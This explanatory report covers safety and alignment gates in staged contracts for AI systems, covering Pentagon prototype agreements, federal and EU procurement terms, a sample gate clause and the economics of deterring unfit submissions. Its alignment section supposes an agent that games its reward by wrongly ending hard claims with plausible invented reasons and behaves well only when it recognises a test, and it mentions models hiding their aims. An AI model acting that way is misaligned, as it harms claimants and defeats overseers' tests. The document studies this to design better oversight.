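# Safety and alignment gates in staged contracts for AI systems

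## What a gate between development and deployment is

A safety and alignment gate is a decision point in a contract for an AI system. The buyer pays a developer to build the system, then deploys it only if stated evidence shows that it meets a stated standard. Safety concerns the harm the system might do, and alignment concerns whether it pursues what its developers and users intended. Armed forces and drug regulators have long used such decision points, and some AI companies now apply their own before they release a model.

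### Commissioning a system and buying one

Commissioning an AI system means paying to have it built or adapted for one particular buyer, rather than buying an existing product. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of federal purchasing by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, includes examples of both. The Department of Homeland Security bought a fixed-price licence for facial-matching software. The Department of Veterans Affairs, after looking at what was already available, hired a single vendor to develop a tool to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. A buyer can try existing software before signing a contract, but one who commissions a system has little to try at that point and has to spend money before learning how well it works.

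A prominent example dates from July 14, 2025, when the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025), which are sequences of tasks that an AI system carries out with some independence. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the workflows would support. All four awards were prototype agreements, which pay for a prototype outside the ordinary procurement rules.

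The ceiling is the most the department may spend, and the sum it has committed can be far smaller. OpenAI's agreement came a month before the joint announcement, and the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists its value as $200 million but the sum committed at signing as $1,999,998. The department initially committed the same amount to Google. By March 2026 the total for OpenAI was still about $2.0 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the procurement record, and the end date had moved a year later, to June 2027.

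The companies' work was partly to adapt existing models. Anthropic described working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models trained further on the department's own material. OpenAI called its project a pilot program to identify and prototype uses. The underlying models were largely commercial, and Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI announced its contract together with products that were available to purchase. So a single system can be partly commissioned and partly bought. Tests of the public model give the buyer some information, but they do not cover the new training, the new data or the tools that the developer connects to it.

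A gate belongs between the prototype and production stages of a contract. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". GAO explains that after a successful prototype, the Pentagon may pay for production on a larger scale, through either another agreement of the same kind or a standard contract.

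### The four parts of a gate

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits commissions an AI agent to process 2,000 claims a day. The agency pays the developer $5 million for development and holds an option, but not an obligation, to deploy the agent for $50 million. The agent reads medical records, applies the rules and decides whether payments start, continue or end. Most of its mistakes are easy to correct, but wrongly ending someone's payments is serious because that person may fall behind on rent long before an appeal succeeds.

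The agency is invented, but the use is realistic. Veterans Affairs already uses machine learning to help assess benefits claims. US federal guidance has a category for such systems, "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on, among other things, a person's civil rights or safety.

A working gate for this agent has four parts:

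- Evidence: the material on which the decision rests, for instance the agent's decisions on 30,000 past claims whose correct outcome experienced caseworkers have established.
- Threshold: the level of the measured result, fixed in advance, that separates a pass from a fail, here a maximum number of wrongly ended payments.
- Adjudicator: the person or body that decides whether the evidence meets the threshold, such as a senior examiner from outside the project.
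- Consequence: what follows from the decision. The agency may use its $50 million option only after a pass.

The other three cannot work without evidence. The agency might set a strict limit and name an examiner to apply it, but if its contract gives it no right to run tests, the examiner would have only the developer's demonstration to go by. GAO found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had a similar problem when it acquired an AI tool for drafting disaster-mitigation plans. A new contract would have taken too long, so officials used an existing one, which restricted the AI terms they could add. As a result, they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award.

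Without a threshold, nobody has to act on the test result. Suppose the agent wrongly ends payments in seven of the 30,000 test claims. The developer thinks that is excellent, but the caseworkers are alarmed. The project manager, who has spent $5 million and promised results, is free to agree with the developer. Something similar happened with Maven, a military program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery. The department first funded it without well-defined requirements, and officials told GAO that they could not hold vendors accountable for their regular deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

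Part of the difficulty is that a threshold needs an accepted measure. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Defense Department lacks standardized and comprehensive AI safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. A buyer can still write a test for its own task, as the disability agency does with its past claims, but must do much of the work itself.

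A missing adjudicator is easier to overlook, because a project can run for months while each office assumes another will decide. If the technology office, the lawyers and the developer all receive the results but none has the authority to block deployment, the agent will probably go live on the planned date. The White House's Office of Management and Budget addressed this problem, at least formally, in its April 2025 federal guidance, under which agencies should obtain an authorization to operate from "an appropriate official" before they deploy an AI system.

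Failing the test must delay deployment, though the developer can repair the system and try again. If the agency had signed for development and deployment together, at $55 million, with a test partway through, a bad result would have embarrassed the developer and changed nothing else. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs did stop a system at this stage. It retired the suicide-prevention tool before it entered production because officials had determined that the tool did not improve on existing ones enough to justify the extra cost. A safety gate must also let the agency stop a project on safety grounds.

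The July 2025 agreements had the two stages, but outsiders could see little of a gate between them. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that a defense official was asked whether anyone had vetted the four companies' models before the awards. The official answered that the department would assess opportunities and risks during prototyping, and declined to say more. The answer did not include a threshold the models had to meet or who would decide whether they met it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called it a missed opportunity to talk plainly about testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, said that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that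 the contracts had moved faster than such assessment normally allows.

More came out in September 2026, when a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by The Intercept produced over 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the prototypes had by then become the basis of AI tools in use across the department's classified networks. According to The Intercept, the documents also assigned some of the work on risk to the companies, which were to supply "risk forecasting" about future models. These forecasts may be useful, since developers know their models best, but they have a clear weakness as evidence for a gate because the company making the forecast gains if its model passes.

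### Milestones, monitoring and licences

Gates are easy to confuse with other controls in the same projects, such as payment milestones. A payment milestone releases money when the developer reaches an agreed point in the work, which may only require delivering something. If the disability agency pays its $5 million in instalments for a design, a prototype and a finished version, the developer can collect every instalment for an agent that wrongly ends people's disability payments each morning. A milestone is a gate only if permission to continue depends on how the system performs.

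Monitoring starts after launch, so the errors it finds have already reached people. An agency that takes five working days to notice a fault has let 10,000 decisions through. Monitoring is still necessary, because GAO warns of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time, and developers also change their systems. In the summer of 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler, which Khlaaf attributed to an update of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Testing Grok before that update could not have shown how it would behave afterwards.

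The law requires a government licence of everyone who wants to do a certain thing, while a contractual gate binds only the parties to the contract. If the disability agent fails, its developer can offer it the next day to another agency whose contract has no gate. The buyer can also grant a waiver, which is permission to proceed when a required test is missing or failed, but a customer cannot waive a government licence. The federal authorization to operate falls in between, because government-wide guidance calls for it but the agency that wants the system normally makes the decision.

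### False passes and false stops

An adjudicator can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a decision to deploy a system that does not meet the standard, and a false stop is a decision to hold back one that does. Even careful adjudicators will make both errors, because a test samples the system's behaviour and samples vary.

Suppose the disability agency will tolerate one wrongly ended payment in 10,000 claims, which comes to 50 people in a year of 250 working days. A faulty agent makes the error twice in 10,000 claims and would harm 100 people a year. A sound agent makes it once in 20,000 and would harm 25. On a test of 30,000 past claims the faulty agent will make six such errors on average, and the sound one 1.5. Chance can move either figure up or down, so the adjudicator's mistakes depend on how many errors the threshold allows:

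| Errors allowed in 30,000 claims | Chance that the faulty agent passes | Chance that the sound agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 78% |
| 1 | 2% | 44% |
| 3 | 15% | 7% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.4% |

If the test stays the same, tightening the threshold reduces false passes but adds false stops. Better evidence can reduce both, but gathering it takes more resources. If the agency had 120,000 settled claims to test on and allowed 12 errors, the chances of a false pass and of a false stop would both fall below 1%.

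The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. After a false stop, the agency has spent $5 million on a system it will not use, the developer loses $50 million of business, and claimants keep waiting in the old queue. If human caseworkers wrongly end payments more often than the agent would, some people also lose their income because the agency was cautious. A false pass is still worse in one respect, because its victims did not agree to the risk and may not find out for some time that a machine made the mistake.

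### Reliability, capability and alignment

The threshold in the table is for task reliability, meaning how often the system does its assigned job correctly under the conditions of use. Reliability is the easiest thing for a gate to test, because the agency has old cases with known answers. Under the federal guidance, the vendor should also have no access to the data used in independent evaluations, and that data should resemble what the system will meet in use as closely as possible.

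Testers separately assess dangerous capabilities, which are the harmful things a system could do if somebody misused it or it went wrong, even if it never does them in ordinary work. The disability agent has access to medical records and the agency's network. If it can find and exploit flaws in the network's software, the agency has reason to restrict its access even if it decides every claim correctly. AI companies' own frameworks rely largely on tests of this type.

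Alignment concerns what the system is trying to do, and how it behaves when it has a choice. If training rewarded the agent for closing cases quickly, it might learn to end payments in difficult cases and write a plausible medical reason for each. If it also recognised test cases and handled those with care, it would pass the reliability test and then wrongly end payments to real claimants. A capability test would not reveal the problem either, because the agent needs no unusual skill to do this. A gate that covers only one of the three can let through a system that is unfit in another.

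Alignment also raises the question of whose intentions count, which mostly doesn't arise for the other two. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the papers from the 2026 lawsuit included a version of OpenAI's contract that sought a model with "minimal refusal rates" for the military's requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that this was a draft and that the final agreement leaves the phrase out. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the executed contract but withdrew the confirmation hours later, so the matter is unsettled. A refusal rate is simple to measure, but a buyer may see a refusal as a malfunction while the developer sees it as the model working as designed.

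Anthropic's break with the department was a dispute of this sort, over permitted uses, and a better test score would not have settled it. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons, arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld one designation by two votes to one in September (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. A district judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation the month before, finding unlawful retaliation. The department meanwhile added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok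 and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*) and prepared to take all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

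## How a contract makes deployment conditional

A buyer who refuses to deploy a finished system may owe the developer damages, unless the contract gave the buyer a right to refuse. Lawyers can create that right in several ways, and some cost the buyer much more to use than others.

### Five devices

A condition is an event that must happen before a duty arises. Suppose the disability agency promises to pay $50 million for deployment if the agent passes its test. If the agent fails, the agency owes nothing more and has not broken its promise, although it has lost the $5 million it spent on development. If the agent passes, the agency must go ahead, even if it has since discovered a danger that the test did not cover. The agency also cannot avoid this duty by obstructing the test, for instance by withholding claims data, because courts generally do not let a party rely on a failure that it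 caused.

An option leaves the agency freer, because it can decline deployment for any reason and lose only what it paid for the option. The U.S. Code's *Contract authority for development and demonstration of initial or additional prototype units* allows some defence development contracts to include an option for initial production. But an option alone is a poor gate, because the agency can also exercise it after a bad result, and officials who have promised to clear a backlog by spring may well do so. The disability agency therefore makes its option conditional on a passing result.

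In acceptance testing, the buyer checks delivered work against the specification before taking it over. The buyer can reject work that does not conform, withhold the price and demand repairs. Rejection causes delay, and a buyer who rejects conforming work is itself in breach, so a vague specification favours the developer. If the specification covers only accuracy, an agent that decides claims correctly conforms even if it also probes the agency's network for weaknesses. After acceptance, the buyer can usually complain only of hidden defects, fraud or a broken warranty.

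Tying payment to results lets the buyer withhold money if the developer doesn't deliver them. NSTXL's *Contract Negotiations and Common Terms Conditions* (2019), training slides from a company that manages groups of defence suppliers, advises negotiators to settle payable milestones early and to treat them as more than a list of deliverables. The buyer has to agree to a higher price upfront, because a developer who may not be paid will ask for more. Withholding money does not by itself stop deployment. If $1 million of the development price depends on the test but the agency has already committed to deploying the agent, a failure means that the agency pays $1 million less but still deploys an unsafe agent.

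Termination ends a contract already in force. US federal agencies can usually terminate for convenience, which requires no fault by the contractor. The agency then pays for the work done plus a reasonable profit on it, but not the profit the contractor expected on the remaining work. Termination for default is cheaper for the agency, and the contractor may owe the extra cost of a replacement. But the agency has to prove the default, and if it cannot, the termination counts as one for convenience under the standard federal clauses. Termination also comes later than the other four devices. By the time the disability agency uses it, the agent may have been deciding claims for months and the caseworkers may have moved to other jobs.

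### The US prototype agreement

Standard federal contracts include ready-made clauses on inspection, payment and termination. In a prototype agreement, officials tailor the terms to each project, so any gate has to be negotiated. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) notes that the freedom to tailor terms attracts companies that would otherwise avoid defence work, but can also reduce oversight.

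The basic rules are in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, usually cited as 10 U.S.C. 4022. A prototype can be a new military use of commercial technology, so an adapted commercial AI model qualifies. Subsection (f) covers the move to production, which works as follows:

1. The department selects the developer by competition. It may skip competition for a prototype if competition is impracticable, but then it cannot use the shortcut in step 4.
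2. The two sides sign a prototype agreement. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, the agreement must set out the conditions for successful completion. These can include success metrics, the criteria that the prototype has to meet.
3. An official determines in writing that the developer has successfully completed the prototype.
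4. The department may then award production to the same developer without a new competition. If it expects production to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must also find in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify Congress.

Writing a safety threshold into the success metrics would not be enough to make the determination in step 3 a safety gate. Under the department's definition, as the Defense Acquisition University gives it, the official can find a project successful if it met its key technical goals, satisfied the success metrics, or produced a "particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production. Suppose a developer built the disability agent under such an agreement, and the agent exceeded the limit on wrongly ended payments but cleared the backlog in a third of the expected time. An official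 could still call that a success. To prevent this, the agreement would have to state that no other achievement makes up for a failed safety metric.

The official also works for the department that wants the system. If production goes ahead under a standard contract, the contracting officer who signs it does not reassess the prototype. The Department of Defense (2022) explained in a rule notice that the contracting officer should receive the finding from the agreements officer, who handled the prototype.

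Section 4022 contains no safety test. It controls whether the department may skip a competition for the production work. A developer whose prototype fails can still bid for that work if the department opens bidding to everyone.

### The Oracle America decision

A competitor's protest showed that the requirement to complete a prototype has legal force. GAO audits agencies and also hears companies' protests against federal awards. Its *Oracle America, Inc* (2018) concerned an Army agreement to move software to the cloud for Transportation Command, which moves US troops and supplies. A Pentagon office set up in Silicon Valley to find commercial technology advertised the project in March 2017 and received 21 proposals, none of them from Oracle.

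In May 2017 the Army signed a six-month, $2.4 million prototype agreement with REAN Cloud to move up to six applications. In August it added the migration of enclaves (groups of connected systems) and raised the value to $9.0 million. In November Transportation Command declared that REAN had met the requirements, although the enclave work was still going on. On February 1, 2018, the Army awarded REAN a production agreement worth up to $950 million, more than 100 times the value of the prototype. Oracle protested within three weeks, and the Pentagon cut the ceiling to $65 million while the case was pending.

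GAO upheld the protest on two grounds. The prototype agreement did not provide for follow-on production, and the prototype was unfinished. The Army replied that REAN had completed the parts it would now produce, so the enclaves did not matter. GAO found this inconsistent because the Army had relied on its prototype authority to add the enclaves. It could do so only if they were part of the prototype, and in that case the prototype was unfinished. GAO recommended that the Army terminate the production agreement.

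GAO's decision addressed only whether the Army had the authority to make the award, not how well the migrated applications worked. The case also depended on a rival with a commercial reason to complain, and a rival may not care whether a system is safe.

The rules have since become looser. Inside Defense reported that in November of that year the Pentagon's acquisition chief issued a memo clarifying "successful completion". The department's definition now allows a useful part of a prototype to enter production while other parts are unfinished, which is close to the argument the Army lost. Congress decided in 2022 that the department need not mention production in its request for proposals, and in 2024 it allowed separate follow-on awards. The statute still requires successful completion but doesn't give a general definition. A competitor could therefore still argue for GAO's stricter reading,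 especially since the department concedes in its *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) that its guide to these agreements lacks the force of law.

### How many prototypes reach production

The Pentagon cannot determine how often its prototypes move into production. A September 2025 GAO review found that the department committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024 and $2 billion to production agreements of the same type. The department systematically tracks those production agreements, but not the standard contracts that follow prototypes. Officials compile the list of standard contracts by hand. For fiscal year 2023 they reported 48, but only seven were standard production contracts. The department had left a field out of its data request and has since restored it.

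GAO also followed 18 weapons programs that used prototype agreements. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for further development and testing before production, partly because those contracts let officials see costs more clearly. Only two planned to use the shortcut in subsection (f). The Army cancelled one of the others, a long-range howitzer, after finding that its turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing. The sample is small, and GAO does not treat it as representative, but it suggests that major weapons programs often choose the slower route even when a faster one is available. A production award also does not prove that a system works, as the Army found with a headset for soldiers.

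Two satellite programs in the sample are more relevant to AI. The Space Development Agency plans to put both into service under prototype agreements, without a production stage, and to field more than 100 satellites by 2026. A gate at the production award would never apply to them. Software can skip production even more easily, because thousands of people can use a working prototype without any manufacturing. The Intercept reported that AI prototypes had already become the basis of tools on classified networks, which fits this pattern. A software contract should therefore attach the gate to a change in use, such as the agent deciding its first real claim, whatever the parties call the stage.

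### Federal terms for buying AI

Civilian agencies have more specific guidance in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2025. According to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, M-25-22 requires solicitations and contracts to address performance validation and testing before award, and agencies should preferably state their objectives instead of prescribing the work in detail.

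An agency that commissions a system gains little from testing before award, because the system does not exist yet. The equivalent time to test is after the developer finishes the system and before the agency exercises its option.

The rule that vendors should not see the data for independent evaluations is especially important here because the disability agency will probably give its developer thousands of past claims for training. If the test claims are among them, the agent may have learned the answers, and a good score would be weak evidence of how well it handles new cases. The agency should therefore set the test claims aside before it hands over any data, and run the test on its own computers so that the developer cannot copy them. Agencies could learn such terms from one another, but GAO found in April 2026 that the four it examined did not yet systematically collect lessons from their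 AI purchases, including lessons about testing requirements.

A second memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), concerns the behavior of large language models, which generate text. It follows a July 2025 presidential order requiring models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Since December 11, 2025, new solicitations for these models have had to include terms on both principles.

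Agencies should identify these terms as material to eligibility and payment, because a breach normally has to be material to justify ending a contract. With the label in place, an agency can terminate for default if it finds that a model does not comply and the vendor refuses to correct it. It is less clear what happens to a vendor that repeatedly tries and fails to correct the model.

The consequence is severe, but it rests on limited evidence. The vendor must supply at least its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model and its test results, material for users and a way for them to send feedback. An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as tests that give the model paired questions on political topics. M-26-04 sets no score that a model must reach, so a vendor could meet every documentary requirement and still supply a model that misleads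 people.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy organisation, objects that vendors in effect assess themselves. Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that companies can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and that the government should not leave testing to those who gain from the results. She notes that M-25-22 calls for independent evaluation. An agency that applies both memos can therefore run its own tests, and her criticism applies most strongly to an agency that reads only the vendor's documents.

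Hickok also points out that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". They should do so before exercising an option to extend a contract, so the option serves as a checkpoint. But a contract without one can run its full term unchanged. By Hickok's account, xAI signed an 18-month agreement in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency, which would run until March 2027. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

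National security systems are exempt from M-26-04, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The Pentagon has nevertheless written it into its purchasing. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a memo of October 20, 2026 gave buyers template language for solicitations and contracts, which they may adapt to the risk of each purchase.

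### The European model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a fuller, voluntary schedule that a public buyer can attach to its main contract. In Europe, the disability agent would fall under it because the EU's AI Act classifies systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk.

These clauses come closer to a gate than either US memo. The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, and must also test it in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. An annex leaves the required accuracy levels blank, which is sensible for a template because a benefits agency and a hospital need different figures. But a buyer who fills in "high accuracy" instead of a figure has not set a threshold.

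The weakness is that the supplier decides whether the system is ready. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and carries out the conformity assessment. The schedule defines delivery as the moment when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. The buyer's main check is an audit once a year or after a substantial modification, and it may appoint an independent auditor to do this. If the audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses it is in default. The buyer could also audit before launch, but the schedule does not require launch to wait for the audit.

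A buyer could add that link in the main contract, for instance by making acceptance depend on a clean audit. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update minor and finds the accompanying commentary of little use for fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract.

### A sample gate clause

If the disability agency has found enough settled claims for the larger test, with 120,000 cases, it could write its gate as follows.

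| Text of the clause | Part of the gate |
|---|---|
| 1. The Agency may buy deployment of the Agent for $50 million but has no duty to do so. It may exercise this option, or let the Agent decide any real claim, only after the Examiner has issued a written Pass. | Consequence |
| 2. The Agency will run the version of the Agent offered for deployment on 120,000 settled claims, on the Agency's own computers. The Developer will have no access to these claims. | Evidence |
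| 3. The Developer will give the Agency, and outside testers whom the Agency chooses, enough access to test the Agent for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour that changes when it recognises a test. | Evidence |
| 4. The Agent must wrongly end payments in no more than 12 of the 120,000 claims, and must refer no more than 12,000 of them to a caseworker. | Threshold |
| 5. The Examiner is a senior official from outside the project whom both parties name before work begins. The Examiner will decide within 30 days, with written reasons, and may refuse a Pass because of the results under paragraph 3 even if the Agent meets paragraph 4. | Adjudicator |
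| 6. After a refusal, the Developer may repair the Agent once, at its own expense, for a new test on different claims. After a second refusal the option ends, and the Agency owes nothing beyond the development price. | Consequence |
| 7. The last $1 million of the $5 million development price falls due when the Developer has supplied everything the tests require, whatever their result. | Payment for the evidence |

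Several of these terms block easy ways around the gate. Without the limit on referrals in paragraph 4, the agent could avoid errors by sending every hard case to a caseworker, and the agency would be paying for an agent that does little more than sort cases. Paragraph 6 allows only one more attempt because each test gives a faulty agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent that makes twice the tolerated number of errors has about a 0.5% chance of passing a single test and about a 1% chance of passing at least one of two. Paragraph 7 provides for the developer to be paid for cooperating, since the agency needs the evidence most when the agent is bad.

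Paragraph 3 is the weakest part of the draft. It requires evidence about dangerous capabilities and alignment but sets no threshold for either, so the result depends on the examiner's judgement. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed metrics for alignment. A buyer who trusted one of them could use it to add a numerical threshold to this paragraph.

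The clause also binds the developer more firmly than the agency. If the AI agent fails and both sides still want to deploy it, they can amend the contract. Oracle could object to the Army's award because a statute limited what the Army could do, but the people whose payments the agent might wrongly end are not parties to this contract and would normally have no right to enforce it.

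## How staging changes a developer's incentives

A gate can stop a bad system and also give the developer a reason not to build one. The usual argument for staging is that the buyer learns about the system before committing the larger sum. Because the developer gets that sum only by passing, it invests in passing, and the buyer gets a better system. How well this works depends on the figures in the contract, and a developer can also invest in passing without making the system safer.

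### What the agency gains by waiting

Investors in start-ups often fund projects in stages. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* describes how they pay for an intermediate stage, such as a prototype, to learn about a project's quality at a lower cost while they can still stop funding it.

Suppose the disability agency thinks the finished agent has a 0.7 chance of being fit, meaning that it meets the agency's standard. Deploying a fit agent would bring a net gain of $30 million, and deploying an unfit one would bring a net loss of $70 million. Development costs $5 million either way.

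| Arrangement | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 70 − 5 | −$5 million |
| Perfect gate | 0.7 × 30 − 5 | $16 million |
| Gate with 10% false passes and 20% false stops | 0.7 × 0.8 × 30 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 70 − 5 | $9.7 million |

Without a gate, the agency should not start the project. Even the imperfect gate makes the project worthwhile, as long as testing and delay cost less than $9.7 million.

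Delay can be a drawback of staging. *Split project* gives the example of a biotech firm that can either look for a complete treatment in one step or first identify a key compound and then improve the formula. The staged route offers a checkpoint, but it requires two breakthroughs instead of one, and dividing a project too finely can slow it down.

A gate is also worth less to a buyer who is confident that the agent is fit. If the chance of a fit agent were 0.95, deploying without a gate would yield $20 million and using the imperfect gate about $17.5 million, because the gate would stop many fit agents to catch a few unfit ones. With these error rates, the buyer does better without the gate once the chance exceeds about 0.91. A developer who wants to avoid testing therefore has a reason to exaggerate how likely its system is to be fit, so the agency should not take that estimate from the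 developer.

### What the developer gains by passing

The developer's expected profit from the $50 million deployment is the profit it would make, say $10 million, multiplied by the chance that the agency goes ahead. If the developer sees only a 50% chance that the agency will use its option, its expected profit is $5 million. The Pentagon's prototype agreements committed only small sums at signing, which gave developers good reason to value the agreements below their ceilings.

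Some developers will also turn down the money. Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR* recounts that Anthropic's Pentagon contract collapsed after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. A larger payment may not persuade a developer to meet a standard it objects to.

If the developer does want the prize, its incentive to improve the agent depends on how well the gate separates fit agents from unfit ones. With the error rates in the table, a fit agent passes 80% of the time and an unfit one 10%. Suppose extra work would raise the chance that the agent is fit from 70% to 80%. The developer's chance of passing would then rise by seven percentage points, which is worth $700,000 to it if the agency always deploys after a pass. Without a gate, the same work would earn the developer nothing under this contract.

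The improvement is worth about $3.1 million to the agency, far more than it is worth to the developer. If it costs $2 million, the developer will not pay for it, even though the agency would want it done. The agency can solve this by paying for the work directly in the development contract.

The developer might instead train the agent to do well on questions that resemble the test. If this raised an unfit agent's chance of passing from 10% to 40%, it would be worth $900,000 to the developer, more than the real improvement would be, and would cost the agency $6.3 million. This is another reason to keep the test claims secret.

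### When an unfit system is worth submitting

A developer who knows that its system is unfit may submit it anyway and hope to pass by luck. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, worked out when this pays, with drug approval as the main example. Let *f* be the chance that an unfit system passes, *b* the developer's profit from a pass, and *c* the cost of trying, which the developer bears whatever the result. On average an attempt earns *f* × *b* − *c*, so the developer applies if *f* × *b* is greater than *c*. To keep it away, the buyer needs:

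*f* < *c* / *b*

If passing a gate brings a profit of $10 million and each attempt costs $200,000, the false-pass rate must stay below 2% to deter developers from submitting unfit agents. At 5%, an attempt with an unfit agent returns $500,000 on average, so it is worth making. At 1%, the average return falls to $100,000, which is less than the attempt costs, and the developer does better to withdraw.

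Whether a test deters bad applicants depends on how much approval is worth to them. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) imagine a trial that costs a company $10 million and approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings $100 million, a company that submits an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average. If approval brings $1 billion, it gains $40 million. If companies submitted 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

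A buyer should therefore work out the limit from its own contract instead of copying the conventional 5%. Tetenov estimates the limit at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial and, in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), at 2.7% for drugs in the top tenth by sales. The buyer also has to count the developer's profits outside the contract. If a pass would help the developer earn another $30 million from other agencies, the limit in the disability example falls from 2% to 0.5%.

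Tetenov's basic model in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014) assumes that the applicant knows the quality of its product and pays for the trial before seeing the result. It also assumes that the regulator knows the cost and the profit, and keeps to its announced rule.

The sample clause for the disability agency violates the assumption that submitting an unfit agent costs the developer money. The agency pays the final $1 million for cooperating with the tests, whether or not the agent passes, so a developer has reason to submit an unfit agent however low the false-pass rate is. The agency could instead charge $200,000 for each formal attempt and pay the same $1 million to a developer that hands over the agent and its own test results and then withdraws, so that the developer would lose nothing by admitting failure.

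Developers whose agents narrowly miss the standard are harder to deter. Under the clause's limit of 12 errors, an agent with twice the tolerated error rate passes well under 2% of the time, but one barely over the tolerated rate passes more than half the time. To deter the developer of the second agent too, the agency would have to lower the limit to four errors, and an agent with half the tolerated error rate would then fail about 71% of the time.

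Full deterrence would keep out more good products than most buyers could accept. Tetenov shows that a regulator with some idea of the mix of good and bad applicants will always set a more lenient threshold than full deterrence requires, letting in some slightly bad products so that more good ones pass. This makes sense for the disability agency, because an agent just over the limit harms only a few more people than one just under it.

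Deterrence also depends on what the developer knows. Tetenov extends his result to applicants who are unsure of their product's quality but judge their chances rationally. An overconfident developer will still apply, and so will one whose model has hidden its aims from both the developer and the buyer. The entry condition is therefore most effective at keeping out systems whose faults the developer has already found.

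### Repeated attempts

If an unfit system has a 5% chance of passing a test, ten independent attempts give it a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Whether retries attract developers of unfit systems depends on the price of each retry. Tetenov points out that if one attempt loses money on average, many attempts at the full price lose money too. But if a single $200,000 fee covers ten attempts, the chance of passing at least one must stay below 2% to deter these developers, or about 0.2% per attempt.

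*A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) reaches a similar result for studies that test several treatments or groups of patients. If costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, the standard for each test can stay the same. If the whole cost is fixed, the permitted error rate has to be divided by the number of tests. Drug trials fall between these two cases. Based on the paper's cost figures, a 5% level for one test should become 3.2% per test for two tests and 2.6% for three.

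AI developers can often make another attempt easily, because they can produce many variants of one model and submit the one that happens to score best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. The site let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site showed that submitting several variants can help even when the models are identical. A contract can prevent this by requiring the developer to name one version before each attempt and counting every attempt on the agency's secret claims.

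The agency still has a reason to allow a retry, because a sound agent can fail by bad luck. The next table uses the same error rates and stakes as before. It assumes that the attempts are independent and that the developer keeps submitting the same unchanged agent until the agent passes or the attempts run out.

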